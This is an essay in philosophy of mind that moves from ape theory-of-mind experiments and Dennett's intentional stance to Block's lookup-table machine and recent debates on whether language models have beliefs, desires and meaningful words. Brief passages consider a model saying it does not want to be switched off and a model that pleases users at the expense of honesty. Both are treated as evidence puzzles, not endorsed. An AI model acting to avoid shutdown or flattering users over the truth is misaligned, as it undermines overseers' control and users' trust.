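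Even on this reading, the canon is hard to apply. Researchers have no agreed scale of mental faculties, and it isn't clear whether memorising hundreds of separate associations is lower than grasping one general rule. The canon also guards only against crediting an animal with an ability it lacks, though denying it an ability it has is just as wrong.

The primatologist Frans de Waal and others have argued that when closely related species behave alike, the simplest assumption is that their mental processes are similar. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, reply that a lineage can evolve something new, since some bats navigate by echoes although their closest living relatives do not. Kinship makes it more likely that chimpanzees think as we do, but we have to determine how similar their thinking is from their behaviour.

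### Apes who watch each other

In 1978, Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Their question is a good test for Davidson's third step, because if a creature without language knew that others have beliefs, the concept of belief would not require language. They showed films to Sarah, an adult chimpanzee whom they had taught to use plastic tokens as words. In each film, a man struggled with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach. Sarah then chose between photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and Premack and Woodruff concluded that she understood what the man wanted.

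But Sarah might have picked what she would have done herself, without thinking about the man. Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman each raised this kind of worry in commentaries, and recommended testing for an understanding of *false* belief instead. Psychologists soon did this with children, but for decades they had no convincing way to do it with apes.

Researchers turned to the easier question of whether apes know what others can see. In 1996, Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let chimpanzees beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), the chimpanzees avoided a person whose back was turned but begged as readily from someone with a bucket over her head as from someone who could see them. Children aged two to five did better. Critics objected that chimpanzees compete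 for food much more often than they ask for it, and may not have known that people can't see through buckets.

Brian Hare, Josep Call, Bryan Agnetta and Michael Tomasello therefore made the task a competition. They put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room, with one piece of food in the open and another behind a barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. The subordinates preferred the hidden piece. The subordinates might have been waiting to see where the dominant went, so the researchers made them choose before the dominant came in. They still preferred the hidden piece, though not when the barrier was transparent. Hare and his colleagues concluded in 2000 that chimpanzees know what others can and cannot see.

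Rosalyn Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli repeated the experiment in 2002 and found no sign that subordinates headed for the hidden food first. In 2007, Juliane Bräuer, Call and Tomasello obtained Hare's result again. They suggested that the two pieces of food in the 2002 study were so close together that the subordinate had little to gain by choosing carefully. The preference therefore seems real, but it depends on the layout of the room.

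### A rule about behaviour

Povinelli's main objection would stand even if everyone obtained the same result. An ape can observe where another ape's head and eyes are pointing and what is in the way, but not that the other ape sees something. If it can conclude from those signs that the other sees the food and will go for it, it can also predict from the same signs that the other will go for it, without concluding anything about what the other sees.

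Povinelli and Vonk apply this to a later study by Hare, Call and Tomasello, in which the subordinate watched someone hide food and could see whether a dominant was also watching. The two explanations predict the same choice every time.

| Where the dominant was | If the subordinate attributes knowledge | If it follows a rule about behaviour | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the food when someone hid it | He saw it, so he knows where it is | He faced it, so he will go there | Hold back |
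| Absent when someone moved the food | He did not see, so he does not know | He was not facing it, so he won't go there | Go for the food |
| Replaced, after the hiding, by one who had been absent | The new one does not know | The new one was not facing it | Go for the food |

One argument for attributing knowledge to apes is that it gives a simpler explanation of their behaviour. The psychologist Andrew Whiten argued that an ape that connects each of five signs of seeing with each of four responses needs 20 separate links. If it sorts all the signs under one heading, "he sees it", it needs only nine, five leading in and four leading out. Povinelli and Vonk agree that chimpanzees sort behaviour under general headings, but reply that the heading could just as well be "he is facing it". On their view, an ape that understands seeing needs this heading too, so crediting it with an idea of seeing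 adds an extra assumption to the explanation.

The argument is sound within its limits, and it also applies to newer experiments. In 2025, Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported that three bonobos pointed to a hidden treat sooner and more often when their human partner had not seen where it was. The bonobos might have been responding to whether he had had a clear view of the hiding, without any idea of ignorance. But the rule they would need becomes more elaborate as experiments accumulate, because it must cover walls, transparent barriers, changes of partner and food that someone has moved. Cameron Buckner, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argues that following such a rule would take as much thought as attributing mental states. If an ape used the idea "he is facing it" in every way that we use "he sees it", we would have to ask how its idea differed from ours.

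### Borrowed experience

Povinelli and Vonk proposed an experiment that could separate the two explanations, adapting an idea from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee first plays with two buckets. She is in total darkness with the red one over her head, but she can see through the blue one. She has never watched anybody else wear either. She then begs from two people, one under each bucket. She has had no chance to learn a rule about how people behave in red buckets, so if she chooses the person in the blue one, she is probably relying on her own experience of wearing the buckets.

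Nobody has reported exactly this experiment, but two groups have used its logic, and both obtained positive results. Katja Karg and colleagues (2015) tested chimpanzees with coloured boxes. Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner (2016) worked with ravens, which hide food and guard it from thieves. The ravens first learned to look through a peephole into the next room. Later, when they heard recordings of another raven from that room, they guarded their food as if a rival were watching, but only if the peephole was open. There was no other raven to see, so they could not have been following anyone's gaze.

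These results did not persuade every sceptic. Kristin Andrews had pointed out in 2005 that a chimpanzee under an opaque bucket also learns that she can't do things such as find food. She could then expect other wearers to be equally helpless without understanding that they can't see. Even on this explanation, the chimpanzee applies her own experience to others, but it remains unclear whether she is thinking about what they can see or what they can do.

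### Where will he look for King Kong?

In 2016, Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tested whether apes can anticipate what someone with a false belief will do, by tracking their eyes as they watched films. In one film, a man in a gorilla suit, King Kong, hits another man and hides in one of two haystacks. The victim goes to fetch a pole. In one version, King Kong leaves the scene while the victim is away. In the other, he moves to the second haystack before leaving. The victim then returns to attack the haystack where he last saw King Kong. The researchers recorded which haystack the apes looked at before he struck. An ape could not succeed by looking at where King Kong really was, since he had gone, or by always looking at the last place he had been, since that was correct in only one version.

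The researchers tested about 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Of the 30 that looked at either haystack in time, 20 looked first at the one the victim should have chosen. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. In a second film, about a stolen stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 looked first at the right box. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about one time in sixty. Heyes suggested that the apes might have been reacting to the colours and movements on the screen. Krupenye and colleagues then replaced the actor with a moving shape, and the apes no longer looked at the right place in advance.

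The apes might still have been using a rule that people search where something was when they last faced it. In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and others combined the false-belief film with the logic of the buckets. Some apes first handled an opaque barrier, while others handled one that looked the same from a distance but was see-through close up. Both groups then watched the same film, in which an object moved while a man was behind such a barrier. Only the apes that had handled the opaque barrier tended to look where the man had last seen the object. A rule about the man's behaviour can't explain the difference, since both groups saw him behave in the same way.

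This is the best evidence so far that a creature without language can understand that another is mistaken. But it relies on anticipatory looking, and several laboratories using that method failed to reproduce the original results in toddlers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it would be hard to accept this kind of evidence for infants and reject it for apes, and doubts about the method also apply to both. Apes had failed earlier false-belief tests in which they had to choose an object or compete for food, so if they do understand false beliefs, they do not readily act on that understanding.

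Davidson's third step is therefore in doubt but not refuted. An interpreter of apes can proceed without settling the question unless she also accepts his second step. The subordinate chimpanzee in Hare's experiment wanted food, remembered where it was and avoided a fight. Povinelli's rule about behaviour explains its choice only if we also say that it wanted the food and expected the dominant chimpanzee to go elsewhere. Both sides therefore interpret the subordinate, though they disagree about whether it was interpreting its rival.

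## Could two systems behave alike and yet differ in mind?

Povinelli and his critics agree about what chimpanzees do but disagree about what the chimpanzees are thinking. They hope to settle this with an experiment for which their explanations predict different results. But we can imagine two systems that would behave identically in every possible experiment, and philosophers disagree about whether one of them could think while the other did not. Dennett's account of belief largely rules out such a difference.

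### Three ways to predict

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's material makeup. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. From the design stance, we assume the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumped the clock full of liquid helium, we would have to go back to the physical stance. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict it will act to get what it wants.

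Dennett first assumes that an agent ought to believe all the truths relevant to its interests and available from its experience, and that it ought to want survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. False beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation. For instance, a man may wrongly believe that there is a snake on a barstool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one there.

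Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense, and that its beliefs are those the most predictive interpretation ascribes to it. Dennett's earlier paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) had, according to Byrne, left it unclear whether such ascriptions of belief were true or just convenient.

One of Dennett's examples is a computer that plays chess. An opponent who tried to predict its moves by following the currents in its circuits would take far too long. But someone who assumes that it wants to win can predict that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett also describes a program that seems to think it should get its queen out early, though this isn't written anywhere in its instructions. He thinks the program can still have that belief, because a belief does not have to be a sentence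 stored in the system.

The same strategy works on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. It also works on clams, on apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even on lightning, which "wants" to find the best way to the ground. A theory of belief that includes lightning seems to include too much. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests that talk of beliefs and desires should bring together cases that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells, and these have little in common chemically. But a single mechanism, a metal strip that bends as it warms, explains everything a simple thermostat does.

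The chess computer is harder to classify. It may protect its queen by moving it, blocking an attack or capturing the attacker, and the currents in its circuits will differ greatly between these cases. But the same search through possible moves produces them all. Bennett's test therefore gives different results depending on whether we compare the intentional stance with physics or with a description of the program.

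### Beliefs as patterns

A decade later, Dennett (1991) made a related idea more exact in *Real Patterns*. His example is a picture with ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, forming five thick black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Sending the rule takes far fewer. If a fault has changed the colour of some dots, we can send the rule and a list of exceptions. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

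How much the rule saves depends on the number of faults. If each dot has a probability *p* of being the wrong colour, the most efficient list of exceptions takes on average about

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)] bits.

Specifying which dots are wrong takes 73 bits when one dot in a hundred is wrong and 730 bits when one in four is. People can still see the bars at one in four. When half the dots are wrong, it takes 900 bits, so using the rule saves nothing over recording every dot. By Dennett's test, the bars are then no longer there, even if the same program printed the picture.

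Chess shows how this applies to beliefs and desires. If the computer has thirty legal moves, specifying the one it made takes 4.9 bits. Dennett reckons that we can usually eliminate nine-tenths of the legal moves by taking the intentional stance, and specifying one of the remaining three takes only 1.6 bits. Over forty moves, this saves about 130 bits. Describing how to recognise a sensible move takes many more bits than that, but we need to do it only once, however many games the computer plays.

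Dennett also imagined a Martian who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone. The Martian and a human both hear a woman on the telephone, repeating that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating the paths of countless particles. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett says the human's success would look miraculous to anyone who knew nothing of beliefs and desires. The particle calculation wouldn't explain why the husband would still have come home if his usual road had been closed.

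Dennett called his position mild realism. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are useful for predicting whether an object will fall over, though nobody expects to find one by cutting the object open. Jerry Fodor, by contrast, expected beliefs to be formulas written in the brain, and Paul Churchland denied that beliefs exist.

### The interpreter's part

Dennett's view is a form of interpretivism. Byrne points out that it does not reduce beliefs to anything simpler, since the best interpretation is what an ideal interpreter would judge, and her judgements are beliefs too. Interpretivists can also allow her to examine the agent's internal workings if doing so would affect her judgement.

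Byrne distinguishes two ideal interpreters. Dennett's, whom Byrne calls the Homely Interpreter, observes people and uses our everyday methods, but never misapplies them or loses concentration. Davidson's is the radical interpreter, who starts from the sentences people hold true. Byrne does not count Lewis as an interpretivist, because Lewis's account of Karl does not need an interpreter. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* uses a similar label more broadly and includes Lewis, because he too thought that the right attitudes to ascribe are those that make the agent reasonable.

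That paper also discusses Robert Williams's worry about giving the interpreter too large a role. If what one person believes depends on another's interests and beliefs, then that other person's beliefs must depend on somebody else's, and so on in a circle. Tying beliefs to patterns helps, since a short description of someone's behaviour exists whether or not anybody is interested in it. But an interpreter's interests still affect which details she treats as noise.

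Byrne argues that both kinds of interpretivism fail. Someone might believe, on excellent evidence, that nobody is observing him, but stop believing it as soon as a Homely Interpreter began interpreting him. Byrne's other main example also applies to Davidson's interpreter. A man walking alone in a forest glimpses a rabbit in the grass, gives no sign of it, and has forgotten it by the time he gets home. He believed that a rabbit was there, but behaved exactly as he would have if he hadn't seen it. He might have mentioned the rabbit if he had met a hunter, but an interpreter who knows only what he actually did can't discover this belief.

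Two people can do exactly the same things and differ in what they believe. Someone who wants to tie minds to behaviour must therefore consider what people would do as well as what they actually do. The cases that follow are meant to show that even this is not enough.

### Pain without a sign

Hilary Putnam imagined super-spartans, who feel pain but have learned never to wince or cry out, and super-super-spartans, who will not even admit to being in pain. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block takes them to show that no behavioural disposition is necessary for pain. People who perfectly pretended to be in pain would show that no such disposition is sufficient for it either.

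Putnam's case counts against behaviourist theories of pain. It is less of a problem for Dennett and Davidson, whose claims are about beliefs and desires. Block adds that it is also not much of a problem for a behaviourist theory of intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all. A clever woman who always pretends to be stupid is not disposed to give sensible answers, but she still has the *capacity* to give them. And it seems that nobody could pretend to be intelligent for long without being intelligent.

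### A machine that looks up its answers

Block set out to describe a system that could behave like another and yet differ from it in mind. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing had proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block considered the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anybody types.

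Block asks us to suppose that a huge team of programmers has listed every conversation that can be typed in an hour with one side's remarks all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its replies, including any clever puns.

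Block compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. The man uses each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the two are really playing each other. He is sure to score one point out of two, because he will either win one game and lose the other or draw both. His results are no longer impressive once we learn how he gets them.

Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because it does nothing except look things up. Its replies are also copies, but he does not think this is the reason, since the machine would be just as stupid if the table had come into existence by a cosmic accident. His general view, which he calls psychologism, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. On this view, intelligent creatures can work differently from us. Block would count Martians as intelligent if they behaved like us but reasoned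 by different methods.

Block uses the case against the claim that a capacity for sensible behaviour is *sufficient* for intelligence. It also seems to count against Dennett, because anyone who knew what Aunt Bertha believed and wanted could predict the machine's replies as well as hers, and a description of her attitudes would summarise both equally well. But an interpretivist who lets the interpreter look inside the agent could agree with Block, since an interpreter who found only a lookup table might withdraw her verdict.

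McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the table is obviously stupid. Suppose a program models Aunt Bertha's mind so well that we count it as intelligent. In an hour it can receive only a finite number of inputs, so a second program could work out and store the first program's reply at every point in every possible conversation. The result would be Block's table. Programmers often store results in advance to make software faster, and McDermott argues that the table would be an "optimized" version of the intelligent program. He concludes that we should grant it whatever mental states we grant the original.

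However, making a program faster in this way can also change how it stores information. Suppose the judge tells the original program that his name is Pradeep. The program stores the name once and uses it in any later reply that needs it. The table has a separate entry for each of those replies. Deleting the stored name would make the program get the name wrong for the rest of the conversation, whereas deleting one entry from the table would spoil a single reply. If a belief has to be one state that can affect many different actions, the original program may have a belief about the judge's name and the table does not. McDermott could reject this requirement, but he would need a reason. His argument does show that Block's verdict depends on a view about what thinking involves, and Block admits that he can't say exactly what the machine lacks.

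### A puppet and a double

Christopher Peacocke, in *Sense and Content* (1983), imagined a brainless human body controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer stores a vast list of what a typical human with a given history would do in response to each stimulus, so the body behaves like a person in every situation. Peacocke concluded that the body has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette". He used the case to argue against the claim that a body has beliefs if it would always move as a believer's body would.

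Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict debatable and thinks the Martian setting makes the case more persuasive than it should be. If Martians chose each movement as they went along, there would be a mind behind the body's remarks, though on another planet. But the computer runs without them once it has its list, and shrinking it and putting it inside the skull would presumably make no difference. The case is then very close to Block's table with arms and legs added.

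If the case did depend on the Martians, interpretivism would face a further problem. The interpreter would have to know whether the Martians could think before she could decide whether their puppet did. But the Martians might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of somebody else, and she would have to decide whether each puppeteer could think before she could decide about its puppet.

In 1987, Davidson described a case in which two systems are physically identical as well as alike in behaviour. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets Davidson's friends and writes articles on radical interpretation. Davidson denied that Swampman could recognise the friends, since Swampman had never met them, and that he meant anything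 by the word "house", since he had not learned it from houses.

The Swampman case therefore counts against the claim that an agent's present internal state and behaviour determine what it thinks. Davidson could reject that claim and still hold that a fully informed interpreter, who also knew the speaker's past, would know everything there is to know about the speaker's beliefs. But an interpreter who met Swampman on his way home without knowing about the lightning would credit him with all of Davidson's beliefs.

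Whether she would be wrong is much less clear than in the case of the table. Suppose Swampman says "My car is by the gate" and walks straight to Davidson's car. If he has beliefs, he believes truly that the car is there and falsely that it is his. If he has none, we have to explain his success without them, although everything in his head works as it did in Davidson's. Davidson's verdict rests on his view that a word gets its meaning from the causes that prompted people to use it. Someone who shares that view can still think Swampman will begin to mean something by "house" after he has dealt with houses for a while. Someone who follows Dennett will credit him with beliefs from the start, because attributing beliefs to him predicts his behaviour as well as it predicted Davidson's.

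### A table too big to exist

Many readers will object to Block that nobody could ever build his machine. Suppose that we write conversations using 50,000 words and pieces of words, and that each conversation has 1,000 positions to fill. The number of possible strings is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4699.

Most of the possible strings are gibberish, but if only one in 10^1000 were a sensible conversation, there would still be about 10^3699 sensible conversations. Block's programmers could save space by storing just one sensible reply to each remark. If the judge supplies half of each string, the table still has to cover more than 10^2349 possible sets of remarks. McDermott assumes longer exchanges over a full hour, which give a total above 10^17,000. He estimates that the observable universe contains only about 2 × 10^185 Planck volumes, each far smaller than a proton.

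Block estimated a smaller number of strings, 10^1500, and accepted that this was still more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to reply sensibly to everything, the possibility of an unintelligent machine with that capacity refutes the definition, even if the machine would not fit in our universe. We could reject this definition without having a better one, just as we could reject a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive.

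This is a good answer if somebody has offered a definition. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott cites, argue that Turing did not offer one. On their reading, he claimed only that any machine that does well in his test *in the actual world* thinks, so a machine that cannot exist in the actual world is not a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also separates the claim that sensible conversation is evidence of thought from the claim that it is logically sufficient for thought, and treats Block's machine as an objection to the second.

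Dennett suggested amending the definition so that an intelligent system must reply sensibly without needing resources that multiply with every extra step of the conversation. Block answered that this concedes his point, because the amended definition mentions how the system works inside. The amendment is also hard to get right. If the system only has to postpone this explosion in resources for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since our own thinking may only postpone it.

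Block also described a machine that would avoid the explosion. It copies a person's behaviour by calculating how every particle in his body will move, which means solving the same equations repeatedly. Block thinks this machine doesn't think either, though he admits his argument is incomplete. The machine is a much weaker example than the table, because its calculation reproduces every step of the person's own thinking in some form.

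### Good evidence without a definition

The size of the table matters a great deal when judging whether a particular system thinks. Suppose an observer can't see inside the system and considers three possibilities: it works out its replies, it reacts to keywords, or it has Block's complete table. ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, worked by keywords. It could answer "My father is afraid of everybody" with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It impressed people in short conversations but rarely fooled them for long if they were trying to find its limits.

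Suppose that a system that works out its replies answers an unexpected question well 95% of the time, and a keyword program 20% of the time. If the system answers ten such questions well, and each answer is independent of the others, the odds in favour of the first possibility over the second rise by a factor of

(0.95 / 0.2)^10 ≈ 5.8 million.

The same ten answers are no evidence against the table. They even slightly support it, since it never makes a mistake. The observer can dismiss it only because she knows from physics and arithmetic, not from the conversation, that nothing could store it.

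Behaviour can therefore be strong evidence of thought without being what thought consists in, but its strength depends on what else the observer knows. If matter were infinitely divisible, as Block speculates it might be, a machine the size of a head could hold any amount of text, and the observer would have less reason to rule out a lookup table. Good answers to unexpected questions are stronger evidence than good answers to common remarks, which a small table can hold.

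Similar background facts protect our everyday judgements from the other cases. We can be confident that a neighbour is no Martian puppet because we know that human bodies have brains and that brains move them. We can also be confident that he has met the friends he greets, because a chance copy of a man is too improbable to consider. If he burns his hand and shows nothing, we may still suspect that it hurts, since his nerves are like ours. These facts don't show how likely an unfamiliar kind of system is to produce sensible replies without thinking. To judge that, an observer needs to know how people built it, and in particular whether they trained it to imitate the behaviour she is treating as evidence.

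## What do the words and actions of language models show about their attitudes?

Language models are an unfamiliar kind of system, trained on an enormous amount of human writing. They hold conversations, keep track of characters in a story and write working software. The easiest way to predict what a model will do next is often to suppose that it has beliefs and desires. Interpretivists hold that to have attitudes is to be well interpreted as having them, so for them the success of these predictions is strong evidence that the model has attitudes. But the training on human writing gives everyone, including interpretivists, a reason to be unsure what the behaviour is evidence of.

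### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from a rival view, that language models are a technology like the photocopier, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own. On this view, a model's words get their meaning only from the people whose writing it passes on, just as a photocopied page of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did.

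The view can also explain how models produce meaningful sentences that nobody has written before. Suppose a simple program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another at random. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, since the words and the form of the sentence both come from people. Lederman and Mahowald think language models do something similar on a larger scale.

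New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution and died in the reaction against the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference if nobody had used it for him before. On the standard account, which comes from Kripke, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing. There is a puzzle only if the model lacked that intention, because then somebody else must have had it, and they consider four candidates.

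People rate a model's answers during training, but models without this stage could probably invent names too. The model's makers might have intended its words to refer, as a thermometer's maker intends its readings to refer to temperatures. But if another team built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if its names referred to nobody. The user who typed the request might supply the intention, but a random process could have produced the same request. The fourth candidate, the reader, seems the most promising, but relying on readers would count too many things as meaningful. If a frog had evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the croak would not mean rain.

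They conclude that invented names are some evidence that models have attitudes. One could avoid this conclusion by denying that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, and they have some sympathy for that option.

### Predicting what a model will do

Interpretivists need to say when attitudes explain behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that such explanations should make accurate predictions, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to use. "The apple wants to fall" is easy to use but predicts nothing, because we can't tell when an apple wants to fall except by watching it fall. Attributing beliefs to the chatbot ELIZA also fails, because a description of its simple rules predicts its mistakes better.

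Suppose we tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history. If we attribute this belief to it, we can predict that it will describe Lu as teaching students and reading French. We couldn't easily work this out from its weights. Attributing beliefs can work even when the model makes something up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if it gave radically inconsistent answers to questions on every subject, interpretivists would deny that it had beliefs.

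Desires have to show in what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask whether models have stable dispositions to act. They don't think the fact that many models only produce text rules this out, since a person who could act only by typing could still have beliefs and desires. They cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. After playing the proposer, GPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share as the responder. Coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs, provide richer evidence. They break a job into steps, test their work and try something else when a plan fails.

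Goldstein and Levinstein also see reasons for doubt, and they leave the question open. Users set the agents' goals, each session usually starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may leave a mix of competing tendencies. The first reason seems the weakest, because an employee can want to finish a job that her manager gave her. They think instability is the most serious problem. If slightly rewording a question changes how a model behaves, it is hard to see its behaviour as serving one goal.

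### Are the words meaningless?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words mean something on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. Suppose Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say her statement is false, so her intention determines what "bat" means, even though her listeners would naturally take it the other way. If a program without intentions printed the sentence, nothing would make it about either kind of bat. Hattangadi and Schoubye extend this argument to all words, since marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves.

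The intentions need not be conscious. It would be enough if a thought about the animal explained why the speaker used the word. Hattangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even such a thought, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. But this is true only at the start of the computation. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network updates the numbers using the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different numbers after a sentence about cricket than after one about caves. Hattangadi and Schoubye could reply that a difference in numbers does not amount to a difference in meaning, but they would need a further argument that models cannot distinguish the two meanings.

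Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen offer another reply. As in Kripke's example of Gödel, people can refer to someone they are wrong about, because they got his name from others who use it for him. Models also get their words from a community of speakers who use them to refer. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that, according to Kripke, the speaker must also intend to use the name as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor when they use it for the pet.

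*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* attributes the intention behind a chatbot's words to its designers. A bank's automatic message to "Samuel" refers to one particular customer, though nobody at the bank has him in mind. In the same way, a chatbot's answers can be true or false because its designers built it to give true ones. This view is plausible for ordinary answers, but Lederman and Mahowald's example of the two teams is a problem for it, because the same model would then produce meaningful text for one team and not the other.

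Hattangadi and Schoubye infer that language models' words are meaningless from the models' lack of intentions. Lederman and Mahowald also tie meaning closely to intention, but they reason in the opposite direction, taking the apparent meaning of the words as some evidence that the models have intentions. To choose between these views, we need evidence about a model's intentions that doesn't rely on how meaningful its words seem.

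### Learned signs of a mind

Human-like text is poor evidence that a language model has feelings. In 2023, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described what they called the gaming problem. Researchers look for feelings in animals by listing behaviours that indicate them, such as tending a wound. A language model is trained on many descriptions of how people with feelings talk and act, so it can meet behavioural criteria like these whether or not it feels anything.

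Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober gave a more general version, the mimicry argument. A harmless hoverfly has the yellow and black stripes of a wasp, and its ancestors survived because birds took them for wasps. Once we know this, the stripes are no reason to think the fly can sting. Similarly, if the best explanation of a machine's human-like features is that its makers designed or trained it to resemble people, we cannot infer from those features alone that it is conscious. The argument doesn't show that the machine isn't conscious.

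A language model's statement that it doesn't want to be switched off is weak evidence that it has such a desire, because its training text contains many similar statements by people and fictional robots. Suppose, for illustration, that a model would write this in 60% of relevant conversations if it had the desire and in 50% if it did not. The statement would then raise the odds that it has the desire by a factor of only 1.2. If a system had never been exposed to human language, its chance of producing an equivalent message without the desire might be one in a thousand. Assuming the chance with the desire were still 60%, the message would raise the odds by a factor of 600. A model's denials are also weak evidence, because developers can train it to deny having desires whether or not it has them.

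Both arguments were about feelings or consciousness, and they apply less directly to belief. A sting is separate from the stripes, but a strict interpretivist thinks believing is just the whole pattern of what an agent does and would do. On that view, a machine that matched a believer in every possible situation would be a believer, however it came to be that way. But an observer only ever sees part of the pattern and infers the rest, and a mimic may match only the parts it learned to copy.

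### What imitation would not explain

One could avoid the objection by giving the model nothing to copy. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed testing machines for consciousness only if their makers had kept them from learning what people say about it. This would be much harder for belief and desire, since almost every story, argument and email expresses them.

Researchers could instead study behaviour that has to accomplish a task, not just look human. Text that merely resembled a programmer's would rarely fix a fault in an unfamiliar program. The false-belief test could be adapted for a coding agent by letting it read a file and then changing the file without notifying it. If the agent is acting on what it read, it should make a specific mistake that depends on the old contents, and correct it after reading the file again. By varying the contents, researchers could check whether the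 mistakes change to match, which a general tendency to sound like a programmer would not predict.

Such a test would give better evidence of belief than of desire, because the agent might pursue a goal only while its instructions mention it. To show that the agent itself wants something, researchers would have to find it working towards the same result by different means, in situations unlike its training, when nobody had asked for that result and pursuing it meant giving something up.

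### The network, the conversation or the character

Before interpreting these results, we have to decide whose attitudes they reveal. The same network can advise a patient in one conversation and write a poisoner's lines for a play in another. If we took everything it wrote to express its own beliefs and desires, they would contradict each other. We could instead interpret each conversation separately, or each character within it.

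Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. They gave the example of a game of twenty questions, in which the model says it has thought of an object and the user tries to guess it. If the user gives up, the model names an object that fits its previous answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits. The character claimed to have an object in mind, but nothing in the conversation had determined which one. A model that writes out private reasoning before it replies could name the object there, and would then probably give the same answer each time.

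Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to deal with instability, which differ on who has the attitudes. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so an agent that wants to win at chess need not care about the poem another agent wrote. The other is that the model has a single stable goal in every conversation, such as pleasing the user, and often says things it does not believe. The second suggestion is riskier, because almost any reply could count as an attempt to please. It explains something only if we can say in advance what would please the user and what the model would do if honesty and pleasing the user conflicted.

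The right choice depends on what we want to predict. The poisoner's desires predict the next line of the play, but they are a bad guide to whether the model would help someone commit a murder. To predict that, we need to know what stays the same across many conversations and characters.

### Measured preferences

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for stable preferences in models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500. They asked each question several times and in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would come out as indifferent. They then looked for utilities that fitted the choices, using this rule:

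P(*A* over *B*) = Φ[(*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / √(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²)]

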